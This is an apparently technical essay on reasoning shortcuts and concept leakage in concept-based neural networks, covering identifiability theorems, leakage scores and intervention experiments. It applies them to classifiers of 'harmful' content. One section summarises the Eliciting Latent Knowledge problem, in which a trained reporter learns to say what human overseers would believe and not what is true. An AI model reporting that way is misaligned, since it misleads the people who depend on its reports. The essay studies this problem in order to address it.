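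The count depends heavily on the rule. Only the correct map would fit the labels if the output were 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, because each combination would have its own label, whereas 16 maps would fit if the output were "exactly one of the two". These counts exclude networks that spread their probability over several combinations. Such a network might give (1,0) and (0,1) a 50% chance each whenever the car has to stop, and the decision would still be certain.

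### When the labels determine the concepts

Marconato and colleagues restate a theorem by Bortolotti and others (2025) that gives conditions under which decisions alone are enough. It needs a deterministic shortcut count of zero and four further assumptions:

- The decision depends on the input only through the true concepts.
- Every input has one definite combination of true concepts.
- Every combination leads to one definite decision.
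- Dividing probability between combinations that lead to different decisions makes the system less confident in its decision.

If these assumptions hold, any system that fits an unlimited supply of training data as well as possible has the right concepts, at least on the kinds of input that occur in training. The fourth assumption concerns the software, and standard methods based on probabilistic logic satisfy it. The first two are reasonable for "pedestrian" but doubtful for "harmful", because people disagree about whether some borderline texts are harmful, and whether other texts are harmful depends on who reads them.

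Yang and others (2024) prove a more negative result. It depends on knowledge complexity, which is the average number of concept combinations that a decision rules out, weighted by how often each decision occurs. Whenever this average is below its maximum, which is the total number of combinations minus one, some extractor makes every decision correctly while its concept loss grows without limit. In the car example, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if half the images require a stop. The maximum is 3, and the average could reach it only if the car never had to stop, so the theorem applies.

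The concept loss can grow without limit because the theorem measures it by the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true concepts. A network can therefore have an enormous loss by being confidently wrong about only some images. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent any function, and it shows only that a bad extractor exists, though training might never find it. Still, good decisions alone do not guarantee any bound on concept loss in this setting.

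*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the concepts as unknowns and the labelled examples as constraints on them. It assumes that there are finitely many possible sequences of concepts and that each occurs with at least some fixed positive probability. The task is learnable if the constraints have only one solution. If they have several, all of them have zero training loss, and more data cannot distinguish between them.

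Training data can fix a predicate's meaning if the network is restricted. Wang and others (2023) studied inputs that split into *k* separate items, such as two handwritten digits, where the same network reads each item by itself. Their condition for a positive result is that the rule layer gives different outputs for "every item is *a*" and "every item is *b*" whenever *a* and *b* differ. Addition meets this condition, but "exactly one of two bits is 1" doesn't, because two zeros and two ones give the same output. The network can therefore swap 0 and 1 without changing the rule layer's output.

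Under this condition, the error rate on concepts is at most on the order of the *k*-th root of the error rate on labels. If the items are independent, a network that reads *a* as *b* with probability *q* makes that mistake on all *k* items with probability *q*^*k*, and the condition guarantees that the label is then wrong. With two items, a label error rate of 0.01% therefore limits the concept error rate to 1%, up to a constant factor. The number of examples that guarantees a concept error rate of ε grows at least as fast as 1/ε^*k*, so halving ε takes about four times as many examples with two items and about a thousand times as many with ten. The proof also assumes that the class of networks has limited complexity and contains one that makes no label errors.

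A rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian in the left image or in the right image" satisfies the condition if the same detector processes both images. The theorem does not cover the original rule, because that rule evaluates two different predicates on the same image.

Designers can sometimes check before training whether a set of rules fixes what a network's outputs mean. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. One rule requires the meanings of the first and last outputs to add up to 3, and another requires the same of the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. If designers are told what the first output should mean, two assignments remain, and a second answer, about either middle output, identifies the correct one. In general,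 with *r* possible meanings and *k* wrong assignments that satisfy the rules, no strategy can always succeed with fewer than log_*r*(*k* + 1) answers, rounded up. Designers never need more answers than there are outputs whose meaning is in doubt.

Their program searches exhaustively for wrong assignments. A wrong assignment is easy to verify once found, but ruling them all out is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A quicker test is to check whether any two meanings can be swapped without breaking the rules. If they can, the rules don't fix the meanings, but the meanings may still not be fixed when no swap works. For example, suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks these rules, but shifting all three meanings one place around the cycle satisfies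 them.

These bounds assume that outputs and meanings correspond one-to-one. In effect, they assume that the network has already sorted its inputs into the right groups and only the names of the groups are in doubt. A predicate that merges pedestrians with red lights violates this assumption, though the search program can be set to look for such cases too. For "harmful", most of the difficulty is in sorting the inputs correctly, which the bounds assume has already been done.

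### Mitigations and their costs

Sometimes a few well-chosen examples are enough. Suppose a system learns to read digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can get both right by reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. This doesn't work for the car, whose training data already contained every combination. Marconato and colleagues compare other methods, of which these are the main ones:

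| Method | What it can achieve | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Can remove every shortcut | In the worst case, people must label every combination |
| Add rules | Removes confusions that the new rules contradict | Takes expertise, and some rules, such as addition, leave no room for changes |
| Train on several tasks at once | Can remove every shortcut if the tasks suit each other | Needs labels for every task |
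| Compare inputs with a few labelled prototypes | Can match full concept labelling | Concepts must form separate clusters inside the network |
| Process each object separately | Stops the network confusing one object's concepts with another's | The system must first locate the objects |
| Require the concepts to reconstruct the input | Stops the network merging things that look different | Allows swaps, and is impractical for complex scenes |
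| Encourage varied or less confident concept predictions | Discourages some shortcuts | Cheap, but doesn't guarantee correct concepts |

Labelling every combination of predicates quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. *AutoSpec*'s libraries contain up to 24 predicates for one application domain, and 24 yes-or-no predicates have almost 17 million combinations. Designers therefore have to hope that a network that handles the labelled combinations also handles the rest.

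Prototypes are the most promising method in this table that needs few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, average the network's internal representations of the labelled examples of each concept, then classify a new input by its distance from those averages. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for concepts, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with abstract patterns. They also report improvements on real driving images. But in the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor concept labels removed every shortcut on the driving task, where pedestrians vary more than handwritten digits do and appear alongside many other objects.

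*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut than confusing two concepts, in which a network satisfies its rules trivially. For instance, a network that never labels a request harmful satisfies the rule "if a request is harmful, refuse it". The specification that passed Moon and Varshney's verifier with an empty record was vacuous in much the same way.

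Designers who cannot remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it. A method called bears trains 5 to 10 concept extractors on the same task and pushes them towards different solutions. For example, one might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Where the extractors disagree, their averaged prediction is uncertain, so people can see which concepts to label next. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept is correct, since all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

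A single network often can't represent this uncertainty, because many systems treat their concepts as independent. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 50%, independence implies a 25% chance that neither is present, and therefore a 25% chance of "go". The network can't represent that exactly one is present while leaving open which one.

A harm classifier that learns its rules as well as its concepts, as concept bottleneck models usually do, can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules, and labelling the concepts doesn't guarantee that it learns the right rules. Many classifiers also now start from large pretrained models, which the theorems don't cover. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that pretraining on huge numbers of captioned images teaches models to distinguish many everyday concepts. But they also cite evidence that such models miss some basic visual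 concepts, and that language models which invent symbols and programs to solve a task can get correct answers from badly grounded symbols.

### Labelling "harmful" directly

Makers of harm classifiers usually ask people to label the property itself. The rule layer then leaves its input unchanged (β(*c*) = *c*), so only the correct map preserves every label, and reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense disappear. Leakage can still occur, because correct labels don't limit what other information a score carries. It also remains uncertain how the network classifies unlabelled inputs, and whether the labels record harm or something close to it.

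The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument about unlabelled cases in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*.

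Goodman argued that having a date in its definition doesn't make "grue" more artificial than "green", because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" as "grue" with the colours exchanged. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it. He proposed that we rightly prefer predicates with a long record of use in successful predictions.

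A harm classifier has no such record. If all its training messages are in English, "harmful" and "harmful and in English" apply to exactly the same ones. Many other predicates can fit the labels too. Twenty yes-or-no features, for example, describe 1,048,576 possible inputs. Even if people labelled a million of them, 48,576 would remain unlabelled, and 2^48,576 different predicates would fit all the labels.

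Learning theory deals with this by limiting the predicates that a network can learn and by assuming that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If there are *N* learnable predicates and at least one is correct, the following number of examples is enough for any predicate that fits them all to have an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

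For 2^1,000 predicates, an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the bound comes to about 700,000 examples. The bound is useful, but it doesn't apply if the distribution changes after training. This happens when a predicate trained on English messages is used on French ones, or when an assistant selects its highest-scoring drafts.

This gives no reason to expect networks to learn grue-like predicates. Their architecture and pretraining favour some generalisations over others, and those may well match ordinary meanings. But evidence that they match has to come from tests on inputs unlike the training data. Such a test can be small once somebody suspects a particular alternative. For example, a handful of correctly labelled harmful messages in French would show whether a network had learned "harmful and in English".

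### Eliciting latent knowledge

A correct label settles whether a predicate means green or grue. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a case in which labels make the problem worse.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor models what will happen in the vault and what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predictor may represent the theft internally, so the AI's owners train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on scenarios where people are confident of the answer.

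At least two reporters fit those answers. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. They give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so both fit all the training data if its labels are correct. Their answers differ when a thief makes the footage misleading, which is when the owners most need the reporter.

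If the owners add such scenarios to the training data and label them by watching the footage, they will label the diamond as present. Training then penalises the direct translator for correctly answering that the diamond is gone, and gives the human simulator a perfect score. More labels from the same people can only favour the simulator. The owners need better labels, perhaps from extra sensors or from AI assistants that help them investigate, but a sufficiently elaborate theft might defeat those as well.

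Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed a series of remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that telling the truth is simpler. But a direct translator has to interpret the predictor, while a human simulator only has to model a person, so the penalty may favour the simulator if the predictor is complicated enough. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but they neither found one nor proved that none exists. Even without such a method, an ordinary training run might produce the direct translator.

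For harm classifiers, the corresponding pair is "harmful" and "a reviewer would judge this harmful". Both apply to instructions for making a bomb, but they may differ on polished financial advice that slowly ruins people, or on computer code with a flaw that reviewers cannot find. A classifier that learns the second predicate, the human simulator, is correct if the company defines "harmful" as whatever its trained reviewers would flag. If the company means damage to users, it needs labels that don't depend on the reviewers' impressions, such as what happened to the users' savings two years later. Disagreement among reviewers is a separate problem, which exists even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

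### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more sweeping claim, that no formal specification can capture harm completely. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and S the information in the specification. The entropy of O, written Ent(O) here, measures in bits how uncertain one is about O before seeing S. In these terms, the mutual information is

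I(O; S) = Ent(O) − Ent(O | S)

The last term is the uncertainty about O that remains once S is known. It is never negative, so I(O; S) ≤ Ent(O). According to Young's theorem, the inequality is strict whenever O is external to the specification. But the proof sketch starts from the premise that O, being external, contains information that S lacks, which is already the conclusion. If S settles every case, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the two sides are equal, wherever O comes from. Suppose a biosafety board publishes a list of forbidden DNA sequences, and O is whether an order appears on the list. The list is external to the machine that fills the orders, but if the machine stores an exact copy, the two sides are equal.

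Young proposes testing the theorem by checking the weak inequality, which no data could violate. Young also suggests estimating Ent(O) from disagreement between human judges, which is a different quantity. For example, if judges agree on every case and half the cases are harmful, Ent(O) is one bit but the disagreement is zero.

Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/Ent(O) as a measure of alignment, but the car example shows that the ratio can be perfect when every label is wrong. A predicate that labels every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful has a ratio of 1, because anyone who knew about the swap could recover the truth. The ratio also stays high when misses are rare. The classifier in the previous section, with 200 misses in a million outputs, has a ratio of about 0.97, although selection can concentrate those misses among the outputs that users receive.

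Young conjectures that no system can certify its own avoidance of harm. The supporting argument combines the ambiguity of words like "harm" with Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. But the argument includes no derivation connecting the theorem to ambiguity. Löb's theorem also applies to precise statements, and it doesn't stop an outside verifier from checking the system.

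A narrower version of the claim is true. If harm depends on facts missing from a predicate's input *x*, as with the text that is harmful in one use out of fifty, then Ent(O | *x*) is above zero and no function of *x* can always identify harm correctly. This also violates the identifiability theorem's assumption that each input has one definite combination of true concepts.

Designers can also stipulate a definition of harm, such as the causal one that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Given a causal model, utilities and a default, a specification could in principle reproduce all of the definition's verdicts exactly. This would avoid the kind of gap Young describes, but people may still disagree about whether the definition matches what they mean by "harm".

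## Laboratory experiments on concept leakage

Even if people agreed on a definition of harm and labelled every training example correctly, the labels would determine only whether each score should be above or below 0.5. The exact score could still carry other information.

Toss two fair coins. The first decides H, whether a message is harmful. The second decides Y, an unrelated fact that some later component has to predict, such as whether the sender pays for the service. A soft predicate gives each message one of four scores:

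| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| H = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Rounding the score at 0.5 always recovers H. But the scores 0.95 and 0.10 occur only when Y is 1, so the score also reveals the second coin, Y. It shares one bit of information with Y, even though H shares none. The predicate is still perfectly accurate, and it also gets a perfect result on a test of whether harmful messages score higher than harmless ones.

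Rounding the scores before passing them on removes the leak in this case. A hard predicate can still leak through its mistakes, though. Suppose it outputs a plain yes or no, copying H 90% of the time and Y the other 10%. Half of the copies of Y match H by luck, so the predicate is 95% accurate. Its output agrees with Y 55% of the time, which comes to

1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits

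This is very little, but it can add up. With 101 such predicates, each with its own coin in place of H, guessing Y from the majority of their outputs is right about 84% of the time.

### Whether hard predicates can leak

Parisini and colleagues say that, by definition, hard models cannot leak, because a hard model trains its concept encoder without the final label and passes on only a yes or no for each concept. But Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite earlier work in which hard concepts did leak, though less than soft ones.

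Both statements can be true because the incentive to leak is separate from the leaked information. Independent training removes the incentive, since it doesn't reward the encoder for encoding the label, but the encoder's mistakes can still depend on the label. Suppose a bone-spur detector errs more often on images from an old scanner, and the hospital that owns the scanner treats the sickest patients. The mistakes then carry information about severity, even though nobody used severity grades to train the detector. Only a hard predicate that never errs is certain not to leak, since its output is H.

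The two groups also measure different quantities. For Parisini and colleagues, leakage is the excess of the learned concept's information about the label over the true concept's:

I(Ĥ; Y) − I(H; Y)

Makonnen and colleagues ask how much the learned concept adds for someone who already knows the true one:

I(Y; Ĥ | H) = Ent(Y | H) − Ent(Y | Ĥ, H)

For the two coins, the measures compare as follows.

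| Predicate | Accuracy | Parisini and colleagues | Makonnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft scores | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same scores, rounded | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard predicate that sometimes copies Y | 95% | 0.007 bits | 0.052 bits |

The last row differs because someone who knows H can spot the predicate's mistakes. The predicate errs only when it has copied Y, so every mistake reveals Y.

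Subtraction can also hide leakage. Suppose H matches Y 80% of the time, and a hard predicate copies H 85% of the time, copies Y 5% of the time and is set by a coin toss the other 10%. It matches Y only 78% of the time, so it carries less information about Y than H does, and the difference is negative. But its errors still carry information about Y, because Y differs from H in a third of them, compared with a fifth of all cases. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, the leakage scores of hard models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset, which is consistent with either a small leak or none.

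A verifier who needs the rest of a system to depend on H alone should prefer the conditional measure, but it is hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues trained one classifier to predict Y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together, then compared their average losses. They tested this method on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. Reducing the leakage lowered the estimates in nearly all configurations, but the results depended on the type of classifier, and a few estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be. Errors like these could easily hide a leak of 0.05 bits.

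### From the first demonstrations to a leakage score

Koh and colleagues noticed in 2020 that some jointly trained models responded badly when people corrected their concepts. Two studies from 2021 helped explain why. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Margeloiu and others used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, and found that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and others then showed that a final head can use soft concept scores to get information about other concepts or the label.

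Parisini and colleagues show the effect most clearly, using a model that has to learn two yes-or-no concepts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and a final label, *y* = *c*₁ OR *c*₂. They plotted the *c*₁ scores from three versions of the model. In the hard model, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a small group near 0.5 where the model was uncertain. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the *c*₁ scores also varied with *c*₂ and with the final label. With λ = 0.01, which gave the concept labels very little weight in training, the scores were distributed more like the final label than like *c*₁. Yet the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 had practically the same concept accuracy.

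Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) turns this into a number. For concept *i* it is

CTL*ᵢ* = max(0, [I(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − I(*cᵢ*; *y*)] / Ent(*y*))

The subtraction matters because a useful concept should carry information about the label. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent fair coins, the label *c*₁ OR *c*₂ has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the true *c*₁ provides 0.31 of them. A score for *c*₁ that fully revealed the label would provide all 0.81. Dividing the extra 0.50 bits by the label's entropy gives a CTL of about 0.62.

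An interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICL*ᵢⱼ* = max(0, I(*ĉᵢ*; *ĉⱼ*) / √(Ent(*ĉᵢ*) Ent(*ĉⱼ*)) − I(*cᵢ*; *cⱼ*) / √(Ent(*cᵢ*) Ent(*cⱼ*)))

The leakage measure is positive when two learned concepts predict each other better than the true concepts do. For example, "beard" and "necktie" are somewhat correlated in photographs of people, but a model's scores for them might be far more strongly correlated. A final head can use this redundancy to make up for poor concept predictions.

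To test whether the scores matter in practice, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the effect of interventions. They gave a model's head the true value of every concept and measured how much less accurate it was than a fresh head trained on true concepts. Two of their soft models, which classified images of simple coloured solids, had 100% accuracy on both the concepts and the final label, so accuracy tests without interventions could not distinguish them. One lost no accuracy when it received the true concepts. The other, trained with a λ ten times smaller, fell 67 percentage points behind the fresh head and got only about a third of the labels right.

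Across eight dataset settings, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. The CTL correlations were statistically significant in all eight settings. But the lowest came from photographs of skin lesions, one of the two real datasets, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in this loss between models. CTL is good enough to compare two versions of a model, but it predicts much less well how a particular model will behave when a doctor corrects it.

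### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues then varied the design of their models and traced leakage to four causes. One is weak concept supervision. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a floor above zero, and beyond about λ = 10 the models often failed to learn the final task. Another is a concept format that can carry more information than the concept requires. For yes-or-no concepts, logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

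Leakage also grows when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the label then depends on something that no concept covers. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also tends to grow when the final head is too simple. With a linear head, which can only add up weighted concepts, leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the true rule was not linear. The encoder had in effect computed part of the rule itself and stored the result in the concept scores.

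Rules that people write by hand are also typically incomplete and simple. This does not damage the predicates unless someone trains them through the rules. For example, if engineers fine-tune a "pedestrian" network through the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian", using recordings of drivers who also stopped for dogs, training rewards the network for giving dogs a higher pedestrian score. The engineers could prevent this by adding a predicate for animals or by freezing the network before connecting it to the rule.

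Based on the causes of leakage, Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If even a very flexible head performs badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and developers who can't get more annotations should conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Otherwise, they should choose a format no richer than the concepts and find the range of λ where leakage is lowest.

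Some architectures allow leakage by design. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score, and its head uses the vectors. This makes it about as accurate as an ordinary network. But in earlier experiments on bird photographs, its accuracy stayed essentially the same after researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts, which suggests that most of the concepts were not contributing the information their names imply. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the visible probability for each concept but increased the information that the vectors held about other concepts. An auditor who checked only the probabilities would miss that increase.

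### A low score can mean that nothing uses the concepts

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial tasks in which they control the true rule. In one, a model sorts small pictures of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, by physical features such as foot shape. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are ten foot shapes, but the training pictures contain only six, and the concept list covers only those six. The list is therefore incomplete, as one written by human annotators might be.

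They computed the two leakage scores for four architectures trained on this list, using a single training run of each:

| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

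The energy-based model has by far the lowest leakage score, but Skirzyński and colleagues warn that the score is near zero because the model predicts the label directly from the image until somebody intervenes. Its concept scores contain almost no information beyond the concepts, and its decisions don't depend on them. Anyone who reports a leakage score for a safety predicate should therefore also show that the decision depends on that predicate.

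The standard model's concept detectors are trained without the final label, so by the usual argument their training does not reward leakage, yet the model's CTL is 0.052. An unfamiliar pointy foot may slightly raise the scores for the familiar pointy shapes, which would reveal part of the missing concept. The CTL comes from a single run, so it could also be estimation error.

In a more direct test, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a concept's score with the model's own answer, rounded to "present" or "absent", rather than with the correct one. Rounding doesn't change the answer, so if accuracy drops, the model was relying on something else in the output. With concepts taken from the true rule, the replacement made no difference to the standard model, but it lowered the concept embedding model's accuracy by 16 percentage points on the robots concerned.

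This test needs no true concept values, which makes it attractive for predicates like "harmful". But rounding also discards real uncertainty that some monitors need, so a decision can change without any leakage. A drop in performance after rounding is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself measure the leak.

### Concept labels supplied by foundation models

Human annotation is expensive, so many developers now get concept labels from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. For images they often use CLIP, which scores how well a piece of text matches a picture. They write a phrase for each concept, such as "a bird with a red wing", and train the concept encoder to reproduce CLIP's scores, so nobody has to look at the pictures.

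*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such designs on three datasets. It found that the supplied labels can differ considerably from those of human experts, and that the accuracy of the learned concepts did not correlate strongly with other aspects of their quality.

The leakage test works differently from the information scores. It ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the final label. Starting with the least relevant concepts, it trains one simple classifier to predict the label from their true values and another to predict it from their learned scores. For example, the true value of "young" may be of little use for predicting the label. If the learned score for "young" predicts the label well, the score must contain other information. The test repeats the comparison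 with more and more concepts and averages the gaps between the two classifiers' performance.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured what happens when people correct such a model's concept values. On skin photographs in which clinicians had annotated seven concepts, a model trained on the clinicians' labels improved from 69% to 84% accuracy once it received all the true concept values. A model trained on CLIP's labels started at 70%, fell to 60% after two corrections per image and ended at 69%. On photographs of 25 bird species, full correction lowered the accuracy of the model trained on CLIP's labels from 85% to 45% and raised that of the model trained on human labels from 40% to 71%. A developer who compared only task accuracy before correction would have chosen the CLIP-based model. The bird figures come from one training run, and the human labels there were noisy.

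Accuracy may fall after corrections because CLIP's labels mean something different from the human ones, so the head can't use the true values correctly, or because the head relies on leaked information that every correction deletes. The rounding test on robots supports the leakage explanation. With CLIP's labels, accuracy on the robots concerned fell by 15 points when Skirzyński and colleagues supplied the true values and by 11 points when they supplied the model's own rounded answers. A difference in meaning can't explain the 11-point fall, because the rounded answers were the model's own.

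Developers can also have a foundation model make the corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a language model with a simulated expert on the robot task, where each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was at chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. When the two swapped only their answers about knees, their results swapped too. Average accuracy over many predicates can therefore be a poor guide to how useful or dangerous the answers are, because the decision may depend mostly on one predicate.

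### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the general view that leakage is a defect, arguing that real lists of concepts almost never contain everything a task needs. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, and people won't use it. Some information has to get from the input to the label by another route, so the sensible aim is to control that route.

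In this proposal, each concept's representation has two parts. One is aligned with the concept, and a correction replaces it. The other is a residual, *R*, which a correction leaves alone. Write *X* for the input, *C* for the true concepts and *Y* for the final label. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

- Sufficiency: I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residuals contain all the information about the label that the input has and the concepts lack.
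- Localisation: given the rest of the representation, the aligned part of concept *i* adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

Localisation is hard to optimise directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the final label after every concept is set to its true value. The hope is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and that the simplest way to reduce this term is to use the corrected concepts according to their meanings and keep all other information in the residuals.

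The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 annotated concepts. The leaky model has a score for each concept plus 500 free activations with no assigned meaning. The comparison model's parts were trained independently, and it has no free activations. The leaky model identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the comparison model. Their concept scores were about equally good at ranking pictures with a feature above those without it (93.7% and 93.9%, where 50% is chance). The leaky model also responded better to corrections.

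Espinosa Zarlenga then asks whether the leaky model uses the concepts in the same way as the other model. Both models have linear heads, so one can compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0.

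This is good evidence that the extra term makes a leaky model use its concepts, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the decisions. A comparison of the top five weights leaves out the other 517 inputs, which can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight. The accuracy gap of nearly 26 points suggests that they do, since the concept scores themselves were no better.

This may be a fair trade for a tool that helps an ornithologist, because a right answer with a partial explanation is worth more than a wrong answer with a complete one. A safety proof, however, would have to cover every value that the 500 unnamed numbers can take. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim otherwise. The paper calls the worry that leakage encourages shortcuts legitimate, says that shortcuts affect neural networks in general, and expressly does not try to refute the worry.

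The proposal's separate residual could still be useful for safety because it shows where the unnamed information enters. Engineers can block that channel and measure how many decisions change, which they cannot do when the same information is encoded in the third decimal place of the "harmful" score.

### When a correction makes things worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), show that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. They use "intervention harm" to mean an increase in the model's error after someone replaces predicted concepts with true ones, which is unrelated to harmful content.

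Their theorem concerns a concept that the model gets wrong with probability *p* below one half. However small *p* is, they can construct a case in which correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by any chosen amount, even though localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails only by an amount that shrinks to zero with *p*.

For example, suppose a model estimates house prices by adding £100,000 if the concept "has a garden" is true and taking the rest from a residual. For one house, the model wrongly outputs "no garden", but the total is right because the residual has picked up signs of the garden from the photographs and already includes its value. When the owner corrects the concept, the model adds £100,000, and the estimate becomes too high by the value of the garden. This happens because the correction doesn't change the residual, which was compensating for the wrong concept.

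Error can rise "as much as one likes" here because it is measured as squared error, which has no upper limit. If the final output is either right or wrong and the concept is either yes or no, correcting the concept changes nothing in the cases where it was already right, so accuracy can fall by at most *p*. This limit makes the result less alarming for an ordinary classifier, but not for a system whose rare mistakes are very serious.

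Verghese and colleagues also point out that people rarely correct every concept. A doctor may check three out of fifty, and the extra loss term of Espinosa Zarlenga applies only to the state in which all fifty are right. They therefore add a second term. During training, they pick a random set of concepts that have already received their true values, add one more, and penalise any rise in error:

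max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it)

They block this term from altering the concept scores, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing its residual or its head.

They tested the remedy on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the fully corrected models had a slightly lower error than the uncorrected ones, but 91.2% of the orders raised the error above its starting level at some point. With both terms, that share fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell by 93%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

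The percentages of bad orders make the problem sound worse than it is, because they count any increase, however small. But even after training designed to prevent the problem, about half of the orders included a point at which the person would have done better not to start, and the problem was worse when the lists were more incomplete.

These results also weaken the older inference, made by Parisini and colleagues, that a loss of accuracy under intervention proves leakage. Verghese and colleagues describe another possible cause, which can occur even when the list of concepts is complete. If somebody corrects "has webbed feet" but not the related "swims", the head receives a combination that may never have appeared in training, and it can make errors even when there is no hidden information.

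### From birds and robots to "harmful"

Some of these findings apply directly to a harm predicate because they are counterexamples. A model can have perfect concept and task accuracy and still depend almost entirely on information that the concepts don't name. That result doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so a high score on a harm benchmark can't rule out leakage. But nobody can infer from experiments on coloured solids how many bits a "harmful" score leaks.

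The experiments also show which training methods reward leakage. Training a harm classifier together with the system that uses it does, but training it only on harm labels doesn't. Incompleteness is probably also a bigger problem for harm than for birds, because an expert can list most of the features that distinguish two species of gull, but nobody can list everything that makes advice harmful.

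The leakage scores are harder to apply to "harmful", because they require the true value of the concept. A program draws the robots, so their true features are known exactly. People can check a bird's features in its photograph, though Skirzyński and colleagues list noisy, missing and subjective annotations among the problems of the standard bird dataset. For "harmful", we have only annotators' judgements. Suppose annotators mark messages in a certain dialect as harmful too often, and the classifier learns to do the same. The "true" labels then carry as much information about dialect as the learned ones, so subtracting one amount from the other gives zero.

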